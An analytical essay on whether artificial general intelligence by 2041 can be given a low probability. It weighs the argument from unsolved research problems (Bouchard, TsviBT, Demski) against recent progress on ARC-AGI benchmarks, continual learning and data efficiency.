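# Can AGI within fifteen years be given a low probability? The argument from unsolved research problems

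## AGI, a fifteen-year window and what counts as a low probability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a capable human. Stricter definitions add a limit on cost, robots that can do physical work, or the ability to learn as quickly as people do. Published estimates of when AGI will arrive differ widely. Some forecasters think it more likely than not within a few years, while others put the chance over a similar period below one in a thousand. Much of the case for the low estimates rests on the argument that AGI depends on research problems nobody yet knows how to solve. Critics reply that science keeps advancing, that a missing idea can be found quickly, and that ignorance about a discovery cannot justify a very low probability. A fifteen-year window starting in December 2026 ends at the end of 2041.

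### Scaling and unsolved problems

The argument mostly concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers make an LLM by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text. The training corrects the numbers as it goes. Predicting text well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Further training teaches the network to follow instructions, and rewards attempts that reach a correct answer so that it learns to reason through problems. After that the numbers normally stay fixed. The model replies to a user's request or, when it works as an agent, runs programs and carries out a task over many steps.

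Scaling means improving such a system with more computing power and data while keeping broadly the same method. It is mostly engineering. A company that wants a data centre ten times larger faces delays, power shortages and an enormous bill, but its engineers can list the steps and put rough dates on them. Nobody can write such a list for an unsolved research problem, because no known method delivers the capability, and more money, data or computing power alone is not known to produce it. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum with one of the lowest published estimates, gave an example in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025). Bouchard wrote that AI models could not learn from video in anything like the way LLMs learn from text, and that a shortage of data or computing power was not the reason. Bouchard claimed that nobody had any idea when a solution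 would come, but did not claim to know that it would take more than seven years.

The distinction depends on what people know at the time, so it can change. Scaling sometimes produces an ability that nobody set out to build. The LLMs of 2023 could already do things their makers had not directly trained them to do. Musser recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced for this reason that AGI had arrived.

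### Four definitions and a warehouse

That announcement settled nothing, because AGI has no agreed meaning. At the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, conceded that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing" and closed the briefing by welcoming journalists to the AGI era. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term. Forecasters need a firmer definition, and four of them have each supplied a different one.

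- Tom Davidson, then writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the first in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). AGI is a computer program, or a set of them, that can match every human at virtually any cognitive task without costing more than a person would. A collection of narrower systems working together would qualify. Robots are not part of it.
- "Transformative AGI" is the term that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, use for a stricter standard, which they took from an Open Philanthropy essay contest. People must be able to train the AI quickly and affordably for nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders understand this to mean systems already at work on a large scale. They set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including a robot body where the job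 needs one and a share of the cost of training.
- Bouchard's short version, in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), is a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems like a human, at a human level of competence. Bouchard has also spelled out four minimum standards. The system must match people in data efficiency (if a person can learn something from one example, so must the AI), in reliability, in adapting to situations it has never met, and in producing original ideas. There is no limit on cost.
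- TsviBT, the online name of a writer on AI risk, thinks of AGI in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* as something that changes the world by the route humanity took. It works out how to work things out, works out a great deal, and uses the results to make powerful artefacts. A narrow program that merely searched for ways to build things atom by atom might be just as dangerous, in TsviBT's view, without being AGI.

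In November 2026 AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture connected to the distribution of the prime numbers, as VentureBeat reported in *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). An AI that can prove major theorems might still be unable to learn a new warehouse job. A new employee might need one morning to learn where returned goods go, which scanner sticks, and what to do with a torn box, while the AI could not do the job even after a month.

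By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's standard, the system is plainly not AGI, because it can't do warehouse work, which is valuable. It would still fall short if it learned the job perfectly but cost $40 an hour. They explicitly exclude AIs that are as intelligent as humans and can advise governments and write well-cited scientific papers, but need too much computing power to compete with ordinary labour.

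Bouchard's standards also exclude the theorem-prover, but the reason is that it fails to learn from a morning's instruction, which has nothing to do with wages. Bouchard gives a similar example of a factory worker using an obscure piece of equipment that few or no online videos show. A new proof would count towards originality but not towards data efficiency.

Whether the AI counts as AGI on Davidson's definition depends on why it fails. If it can't grip boxes, the failure is physical and it might still qualify. If it can't learn the workplace's rules, the failure is cognitive, and it would presumably have the same problem in any office with its own habits and exceptions. It could then hardly be said to perform "virtually any" cognitive task.

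TsviBT's definition is the hardest to apply. Finding a proof can mean inventing concepts and methods, which resembles working out how to work things out. But TsviBT warns against inferring general understanding from success at tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in examples. A proof that a computer can check is at least easy to score. VentureBeat also noted that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. The present theorem-provers therefore probably do not qualify. A successor that chose its own problems and devised its own methods might qualify, even if it could not sort returned goods.

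The same case is hard to place on a single scale of AI ability, such as the one Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. On his scale, minimal AGI handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI, which Legg expected three to six years later, covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories. An AI that proves famous conjectures but can't pick up the rules of a warehouse has some of the abilities of full AGI without qualifying as minimal AGI.

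Such differences in definition change the probability people give. Suppose two people agree on how likely every outcome is by 2041. Both give a 50% chance that AI will be able to do any cognitive task at human cost, and a one-in-five chance that, if it can, cheap and capable robots will also be at work everywhere. If one uses Davidson's definition and the other means transformative AGI, the first will put the probability of AGI at 50% and the second at 10%.

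Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 60% chance that someone will invent the algorithms for transformative AGI by 2043, but only a 0.4% chance that transformative AGI will exist by then. Most of the gap comes from further requirements, including faster training, low running costs, robots, chip factories and no disruptive war. The 0.4% therefore doesn't measure how hard the missing algorithms are to find.

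### Credence, calibration and base rates

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Suppose you are meeting a friend for dinner at seven and think there is a 30% chance that she will be late. That figure reflects what you know, and she may already be on the train, with her arrival time effectively settled. Davidson likewise presents his figures for AGI as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances.

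If your friend was late for six of your last twenty dinners, 30% is also the base rate, which is how often events of that class have happened, before you look at the details of tonight. You choose the class, and counting only dinners on rainy Fridays might give 50%. A message that she left work early should then lower your estimate.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If you say on many evenings that there is a 30% chance your friends will be late, and they are late on about 30% of those evenings, you are well calibrated. A single late arrival isn't enough to show whether you are.

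Both of the last two ideas are hard to apply to AGI. There are no past arrivals to count, only decades of unsuccessful attempts, and those failures alone do not justify a credence of zero. Davidson illustrates this with a problem from the mathematician Laplace, in which someone who knows nothing of the universe except that the sun has risen three times should not be certain that it will rise a fourth time. Davidson therefore looks to other classes of event, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Choosing a class is a matter of judgement, and he says that the resulting probability depends heavily on the choice.

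Calibration is hardest to check for very small probabilities. A forecaster needs about a hundred forecasts of 1% to expect one of the events to happen, and about a thousand forecasts of 0.1%. Nobody has a record that long on inventions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders offer some evidence of their calibration. Sanders came 15th among roughly 10,000 entrants in the SciCast technology forecasting tournament, though most entrants did not stay active, and Allyn-Feuer wrote in June 2020 that effective Covid vaccines would probably reach people at scale late that year. This is decent evidence of skill on questions that resolve within a few years, but it isn't enough to tell whether events they put at 0.4% happen four times in a thousand.

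### Below 50%, below 10%, below 1%

People who call AGI "unlikely" within some period may mean that it has less than an even chance, less than one chance in ten, or less than one in a hundred. In the contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered, the judges' own credences for AGI by 2043 ran from about 10% to about 45%, so everyone involved could agree that it was unlikely in the first sense. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's essay was entirely about how much lower the probability should be.

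Moving from 50% to a low probability takes strong evidence, and odds show this better than percentages do. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 10% is 1 to 9, 1% is 1 to 99, and 0.1% is 1 to 999. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, new evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of that evidence if AGI were coming within the window, divided by its probability if AGI were not. To go from even odds to 10%, a person needs evidence that is nine times as probable if AGI will not arrive by the deadline as if it will. Going from 10% to 1% takes a further factor of eleven, and going from 1% to 0.1% takes a further factor of about ten.

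An argument can therefore establish one level of low probability but not the next. Someone may accept that an essential idea is missing, conclude that AGI by 2041 is less likely than not, and still have no good reason to prefer 0.02% to 20%. People insure their homes against fires that are far less likely than one in ten, so a probability below 10% is not in itself a reason to ignore a possibility. At one in several thousand, though, many people would stop planning for it.

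### The estimates

None of the main forecasts ends in 2041. If a person keeps the same definition and information, their probability of AGI cannot fall as the deadline moves later, so their figure for 2032 is a minimum for 2041 and their figure for 2043 is a maximum. These limits don't hold between people who define AGI differently. Bouchard first put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000, and about three weeks later put the chance by the end of 2034 at significantly less than 1 in 5,000. The tighter limit over a longer window means that Bouchard had become more confident that AGI would not arrive in that time.

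A low probability for the near term need not mean doubt about the long term. TsviBT gives a further 40–45% chance that AGI arrives in the 45 or so years after the first 10 to 15, but calls the numbers little better than guesses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100.

At the high end, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts two milestones of its own. One is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The other is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. This sets a higher standard of skill than Davidson's definition but leaves out his limit on cost. The forecast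 for the superhuman AI researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

| Forecast | Date | What has to exist | Window | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard | November 2025 | AI with human data efficiency, reliability, adaptability and originality | By the end of 2032 | Under 0.1% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | AI doing nearly all valuable tasks at $25 an hour or less, at scale | By 2043 | 0.4% |
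| TsviBT | About 2023 | AI that works out how to work things out | The next 10–15 years | 3–10% |
| Davidson | 2021 | AI doing virtually any cognitive task at no more than human cost | By the end of 2036 | About 8% (range 1–18%) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | By the end of 2027 | "Likely", so above 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% |

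## The argument from unsolved research problems

The case for a very low probability rests on four premises.

1. AGI requires certain capabilities that present AI systems lack.
2. Scaling present methods will not supply them.
3. Researchers have made little progress on them.
4. Problems of this kind take a long time to solve.

If all four are true, the argument runs, AGI within the window is very unlikely.

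Premise 1 depends largely on how AGI is defined. How well current systems remember, plan and handle unfamiliar tasks is evidence about premises 2 and 3. The evidence on premise 4 is mostly historical, such as how long earlier breakthroughs took to find and build, and how often ambitious technologies arrived within a given number of years. The number of separate steps remaining also matters. The record of confident forecasts is relevant to the conclusion because it helps to show how low a probability anyone can justify from premises that might be wrong.

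### Bouchard's six problems

Bouchard set out the argument in two essays, published in October and November 2025. The October essay lists six problems that researchers must solve before anyone can build AGI.

- **Hierarchical planning:** carrying out a task that contains other tasks. Making a sandwich includes getting the bread, which includes walking to the kitchen without treading on the cat.
- **Continual learning:** going on learning after training ends, as people do.
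- **Learning from video:** text comes in words, and a model can rank the likeliest next word, but a single pixel means nothing and the possible next frames are too many to list.
- **Data efficiency:** Bouchard mentions a model that needed 1,000 photographs of bananas to recognise them 91% of the time.
- **Generalisation:** coping with what the training data barely covered, such as a cartoon banana after all those photographs.
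- **Reliability:** getting a task right 99.999% of the time, where people manage that, instead of 90%.

Bouchard claims that LLMs represent no progress on any of the six.

The November essay defends premise 2 against the view that AI can make up for inefficient learning with enough data and computing power. Bouchard measures the inefficiency with AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar could not learn the game from scratch, so it first imitated 971,000 human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A human professional who practised for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have played for about 23 years. Even on this deliberately high estimate of human practice, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

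Bouchard's first objection to simply supplying 2,500 times the experience is physical. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated what it would take to scale up reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, by as much again as companies have already scaled it for LLMs. It would need a million new data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year, for what Bouchard expects would be a modest gain. For many skills, the data doesn't exist either. Therapists seldom record their sessions, and people negotiate large deals in private. Video might fill some of the gaps, but learning from it is one of the unsolved problems. Even a complete set of recordings would go out of date. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar stopped rising in the rankings because opponents who met it repeatedly learned how to beat it, while it learned nothing from them.

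These are good reasons to doubt that scaling alone will be enough, but weaker reasons to expect progress to halt. Ord's calculation applies to one training method at its present efficiency, and companies are still adding computing power very quickly. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites data showing that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months.

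Bouchard's last reason has already failed. Bouchard argued that LLMs, despite perhaps a billion users, had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field, and might not do so even with a million times more data and computing power. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described a change from shock at AI's mathematical power to something closer to wonder. In August, METR's *Q* (2026), a note from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported a clear change in the pace of discovery in mathematics and in the search for security flaws in software. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months later. Bouchard can still make the more modest claim that AI generalises badly for the amount of experience it gets. But the original claim was about as confident as the rest of the essay and was wrong within a year, which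 is a reason to be wary of a figure like one in a thousand.

Even if every step were sound, the argument would not show that AGI is unlikely by 2041. Bouchard calls AGI very unlikely within "the next five to ten years", which means until 2035 at the latest and leaves out the last six years of the fifteen-year window. Beyond 2035, Bouchard thinks it hopeless to guess whether AGI is 30, 60, 90 or 120 years away, partly out of a distrust, shared with the physicist David Deutsch, of any trend that nobody can explain.

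### TsviBT's missing ideas

TsviBT makes a similar argument in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, but without listing capabilities. TsviBT argues that AGI needs a set of significant ideas about intelligence. Past examples include probability distributions, universal computation and gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network's numbers during training. Such ideas depend heavily on a few exceptional thinkers, and one idea often has to come before another. TsviBT believes, "though not super strongly", that humanity doesn't yet have enough of these ideas.

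The order matters because money can't do much to change it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, has argued that the chance of AGI per year is unusually high now because companies are increasing computing power about four times as fast as in most of AI's history, and so each year they reach many more of the amounts that might be enough. TsviBT accepts this logic only if all the necessary inputs are growing. The supply of people doing original work on intelligence has grown much less, many of the new researchers are pursuing the same few ideas, and hiring more of them barely speeds up work in which each insight depends on the last.

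Others expect AGI soon because the old obstacles have gone and nothing seems to block present systems from developing into it. TsviBT replies that a bridge doesn't hold weight just because nothing is stopping it; somebody has to work out how to carry the load. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed to an exception in farmers, who bred better animals while understanding almost nothing about what went on inside them. But the breeders started with animals whose working parts had already evolved, and TsviBT sees nothing comparable for AI researchers to draw on. The prediction that somebody will find whatever ideas are missing, because so many people are trying, may be right, but it isn't evidence that we already have them.

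TsviBT argues that the first working version of an idea is rarely the powerful version people had in mind, and so disputes claims that "we just need X", where X might be memory, continual learning or self-play. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered board games by playing against itself. The contests between living things that drove evolution are also a sort of self-play, as are children's games, but both are far richer than what AlphaZero did. For the same reason, it is risky to use Bouchard's six problems as a checklist. A laboratory could announce next year that it had solved continual learning when it had solved only a narrow form of it.

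TsviBT estimates a 3–10% probability of AGI over the 10 to 15 years from 2023. This is higher than the argument alone would give, because TsviBT added an allowance for model uncertainty, the chance that the reasoning is mistaken. Even a small allowance can raise an estimate considerably. If an argument implies 1%, but there is a one in ten chance that it is wrong and the right figure is 40%, the total is about 5%.

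Readers of the essay questioned how much could be missing. Max H noted that evolution had reached human intelligence by blind trial and error, so there could be only so many separate, very hard obstacles. Vladimir Nesov argued that people who have new parts to tinker with can find a simple experiment by intuition, without understanding why it works, and that AI researchers had recently acquired a great many such parts. In a 2025 comment on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Nick Tarleton asked why a cleverer way of training continuously might not be enough, with brute force making up for slow learning. TsviBT replied that slow learning is a worry mainly because it suggests that the machine lacks whatever lets people form new concepts, and that more data wouldn't necessarily provide this.

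I don't see how to settle that exchange by reasoning alone, but TsviBT suggested some observations that would count as evidence. An AI might come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, do insightful science by itself, or match the LLMs of the time with 300 times less training data. TsviBT later thought the factor of 300 should have been 1,000 or 3,000.

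In early 2025 TsviBT reaffirmed the essay, and later that year put the chance of AGI by 2030 at around 0.5–1%. TsviBT thought that anyone whose median date was 2029, or who gave AGI by 2029 less than a 0.05% chance, was either overconfident or knew something decisive that TsviBT did not. Bouchard's figure for AGI by the end of 2034, well under 0.02%, is below that lower limit even though it allows five more years. Their definitions of AGI differ, but Bouchard's is hardly stricter by enough to explain the gap.

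### Can past gains predict truly new ones?

In mid-2025 TsviBT debated this with Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* At the start, Demski gave a 50–60% probability that an AI better than people at almost everything, which is a higher bar than AGI, would exist by about 2030.

TsviBT suspected that such confidence came from an argument with a missing step. AI systems keep succeeding at new tasks, and people conclude that current research will soon produce success at truly novel tasks too, even though the systems do much worse at those. TsviBT asked what justifies this induction.

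Demski answered that laboratories change their methods when the old ones stop producing progress. A model that only imitates human text can't be expected to do much better than the people who wrote it. With ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI added training on human judgements of the answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. The reasoning models of 2024 learned from problems whose answers a computer can check, so they could in principle go beyond what people can judge. Demski saw no reason why more changes shouldn't follow these two, which came within about two years. He also doubted that the technology was inherently inefficient at learning. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained models on roughly as much language as a person encounters, and matched GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. TsviBT was unimpressed because GPT-2 was far worse than the models of 2025.

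TsviBT compared extrapolating from past LLM progress to watching the number of horses on a carriage go from one to two to four to eight, and predicting a horse-drawn carriage that can pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become vastly more powerful, but engineers had to invent other ways of moving them. TsviBT thought LLMs had improved so fast because they were absorbing a store of human writing that was now largely used up. Further methods might well exist, but a forecaster couldn't extend the old curve on the assumption that researchers would find them in time.

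Mateusz, an attendee at an earlier live debate, had argued that Demski could suggest a fix for every weakness TsviBT named, but there would presumably be others that nobody had named yet. Demski would need a general understanding of intelligence to be sure of fixing them all. Demski replied that this was a good argument about AI safety, where one missed problem might be fatal, but a poor one about AI capabilities, because a team whose new model fails can try again as often as its resources allow. He added that researchers don't have to fix every weakness themselves, because they only have to make AI good enough at research to speed up the rest of the work.

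I think Demski was right about the retries, and they weaken premise 4. A field that gets quick feedback can solve problems it doesn't understand. But even with unlimited attempts, researchers don't know how many problems are left, and TsviBT worried that there was one very large one. On this view, AGI needs rare ideas that most researchers never have in a lifetime, and freeing up their time won't produce ten times as many. Working three times faster on something else doesn't help either. Demski thought that AI research had been held back more by the labour of testing ideas than by a shortage of them. A professor's design might take 30 years of graduate students' work to build. If AI cut that to a few weeks, researchers could try all the neglected ideas and learn from the failures.

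By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%. He had concluded that his forecast depended on one or two more changes of method being enough to reach AGI, or on scaling reaching it before money ran short around 2028. TsviBT had not changed position and still wanted evidence that current systems were even slightly creative.

Events since then have favoured Demski on the speed of research. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions to a METR report on AI's contribution to AI research, and found many people bringing their forecasts forward, though sceptics remained. It is less clear whether the faster work is producing the kind of idea TsviBT had in mind. In the August note, METR looked at seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient and found no clear acceleration in any of them. One of the seven, matrix multiplication, has since advanced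 sharply. Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof in November that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The exponent measures how fast the work grows with the size of the tables of numbers being multiplied, and decades of earlier effort had lowered the best known bound to about 2.37. The result is impressive, but it does not give machines a new way to learn.

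### From "nobody knows" to a small number

In the dialogue, TsviBT argues that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas, and that there is no strong evidence that we have most of them. TsviBT concludes that we know fairly little about when AGI will come and should spread the probability over a long period. Demski objects that this reasoning is loose, since it would also make the first bridge look distant to people who were busy building one. Even if TsviBT is right, a wide spread of dates leaves some probability for the next fifteen years, and the argument doesn't show that this probability is tiny.

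Bouchard runs into the same difficulty. Much of Bouchard's confidence comes from finding impossible or contradictory steps in other people's accounts of how AGI could arrive within seven years. These criticisms, if correct, refute those accounts but don't rule out a discovery that nobody has described. Bouchard allows that the missing knowledge might come soon ("Well, maybe it could"), but also that it might take much more than a century.

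If the chance of AGI were the same every year, a probability of 0.1% over seven years would mean a chance of about one in 7,000 each year and an average wait of some 7,000 years. Nobody who thinks AGI could easily be 30 years away believes that. With a constant annual chance and even odds of AGI within 30 years, the probability would be 15% for the first seven years and 29% for the first fifteen. If the even-odds date were 120 years away, the figures would still be 4% and 8%. To reach 0.1%, Bouchard has to think that the chance is almost zero now and will rise steeply later, and needs a reason to think so.

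A sequence of missing ideas could be a reason to give AGI within fifteen years a low probability. TsviBT suggested modelling the wait with a mixture of Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for several events to happen one after another. Suppose each idea takes ten years to find on average, and work on one can't begin until the previous one is found. If k ideas are missing, the probability of finding them all in time is 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!), where x is the length of the window divided by the average time per idea, or 1.5 for fifteen years.

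| Ideas still missing | Probability of finding them all within 15 years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 6 | 0.4% |

The ten-year figure is invented, and the model leaves out the time it takes to turn an idea into a working system. But it shows why it matters that TsviBT doesn't know how many ideas are missing. Someone who is sure that six are missing can put the probability of AGI within fifteen years at 0.4%, while someone who thinks every number from one to six is equally likely should put it at 25%. Even someone who is 98% sure of six, and gives the other 2% to a single missing idea, should put it at 2%, and most of that comes from the one-idea case.

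Confidence in premise 2 isn't enough on its own to justify a low probability of AGI within fifteen years. In a comment on Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis was more sure than ever that LLMs would not scale to AGI, but still gave a total of about 20% to outcomes in which they scale to a transformative technology or something more extreme.

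Premise 4 therefore needs a minimum time, or at least good evidence that quick solutions are very rare. "Such problems take a long time" might only mean that they take 40 years on average, in which case quite a few could still take ten. A forecaster could try to show that several discoveries must come in order and each takes years, or that similar problems in the past, at a similar stage, were almost never solved within fifteen years. Bouchard hints at another possibility by remarking that we have no reason to expect the knowledge to arrive suddenly, "with no warning or lead up". If signs of important discoveries usually appear many years ahead, and there are none now, a very low probability of AGI by 2032 begins to look reasonable. A very low probability by 2041 would be harder to defend, because the first signs could appear in 2030 and leave researchers eleven years to finish the work.

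## How far the listed problems have been solved

Premise 3 depends on Bouchard's claim that LLMs represent no progress on any of the six problems, and premise 2 depends on the prediction that scaling won't change this. Results from the fourteen months since October 2025 are relevant to both claims. Premise 1 is also open to question, because AGI may not need the human version of an ability if something else serves the same purpose, as a diary can partly replace a good memory.

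### Generalisation

Generalising means performing well on cases unlike those in the training data. This is hard to test in an LLM because it has been trained on so much text that few questions are certain to be new to it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to avoid this problem. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the rules use only concepts that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

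The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. In trials with 400 people, at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, and IntuitionLabs puts the average time at about 2.3 minutes. The foundation also holds an annual contest in which programs must run offline on limited hardware, so entrants can't use the largest commercial models. The best entry in 2025 scored 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). A year later Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

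*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. The system fits an openly available LLM onto four modest graphics chips and runs it as several independent agents. Each agent writes a small program to transform the grids and tests it on the examples, and another agent inspects the results and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary design and training choices, none of them decisive. This progress is hard to place in Bouchard's scheme because it needed neither a much larger model nor a fundamental discovery.

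In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small video games. An agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). To score 100%, it must complete every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline, which comes from first-time players. At launch the best model scored 0.51%.

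| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November–December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the provider adapter, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it grows too long.

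Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, drew attention to the gap between the two results. But a model that loses its reasons for every move between turns is at an odd disadvantage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use. By that rule, the higher scores fairly measure what the whole system can do, and the standard scores are better for comparing companies.

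The games are still much tidier than most of life. They respond at once to every action, have only a few mechanisms and come to a definite end. Companies can also train their models on similar material. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that the reasoning of the best models remained limited by how well their training covered the relevant knowledge. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, called GPT-6 Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but said that nobody knew how robustly it could model a new environment. He expected many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, but users were reporting failures elsewhere, as the Brazilian site TecStudio noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

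Chollet's position is consistent with both the score and the failures. The Decoder reported that when ARC-AGI-3 came out, he argued that a true AGI would eventually solve it because ordinary people can. That makes solving it necessary for AGI, but not sufficient. His foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and is now preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test the "invention gap", meaning tasks that need a new idea instead of a known one applied well. Chollet's much-quoted remark that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years predates all these results, since Voss (2026) dates it to 2024 in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*.

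Bouchard's claim that there has been no progress is therefore wrong about generalisation. A sceptic can still hold that AI generalises only by recombining concepts it already has, but that may be enough for a job that involves familiar concepts in unfamiliar arrangements.

### Continual learning

A system capable of continual learning would get better at a job with experience and keep its older skills. Deployed LLMs don't learn this way, so developers use substitutes. One is the context, the text the model can take into account at one time. Another is a set of files the model writes and reads back later.

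ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing these substitutes, because an agent must apply what it discovers on earlier levels to later ones. Frieder's agents try a few actions at a time and keep files of the rules they have confirmed, the guesses they have ruled out and the scripts they can reuse. When the context fills up and an agent has to start a new one, it still has these files. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, although nobody trained the model on the test games.

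GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a well-known open problem in mathematics but did badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the trouble to forgetting. When engineers let the model keep its reasoning and condense long records, its score tripled. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) reported a larger effect from its own agent software, which raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. Neither improvement required changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

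Written memory can largely replace learning in a task that lasts a few hours, but it is harder to do so in a job that lasts for years. In the warehouse example, an AI could easily write down where returned goods go and which scanner sticks. It would have more trouble recording how an experienced packer judges that a torn box will survive another journey, because the packer may not be able to explain it. The file would also grow, and the AI would have to find the right note when it needed it. However carefully it read its notes, it would not get better at the job through practice.

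Changing the weights might remove that limit, but new training tends to damage old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin et al., 2025) found that ordinary training on new facts lowered a model's score on a separate set of general questions by 89%. Changing only the small part of the model's memory most relevant to the new facts lowered the score by 11%, and the model learned just as much. This is real progress on forgetting, but the model was learning a list of facts, which is much easier than learning a trade.

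AI companies already have a slow form of continual learning, because they can use experience with one model to train the next. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A new model may be better at packing boxes in general, but it won't know the practices of a particular warehouse unless somebody has recorded them and is willing to share them.

Continual learning in Bouchard's sense remains unsolved. Whether AGI needs it depends on how much of human work people can write down, and nobody has measured that. For an office job with good records, an AI may need very little beyond files and a long context. But Bouchard's definition requires an AI to match people at learning, so an AI that relies on files would meet it only if it could use them to pick up new skills as quickly as a person does.

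### Data efficiency

Data efficiency is how much experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill. Bouchard's main example was the StarCraft system AlphaStar, which trained on 60,000 years of play against itself. Before that, it imitated human games that Bouchard calculated to total only 18.5 years of continuous play. DeepMind found that the version trained only on imitation was already better than 84% of human players, so more than 99.9% of AlphaStar's experience went into improving from good amateur to grandmaster.

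AlphaStar shows how wasteful reinforcement learning can be, but it is weaker evidence about LLMs because it started with no knowledge and learned only StarCraft. An employer would care more about how much experience a system needs to learn a new task after its general training. ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to this by counting actions. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and kept track of them in a private shorthand.

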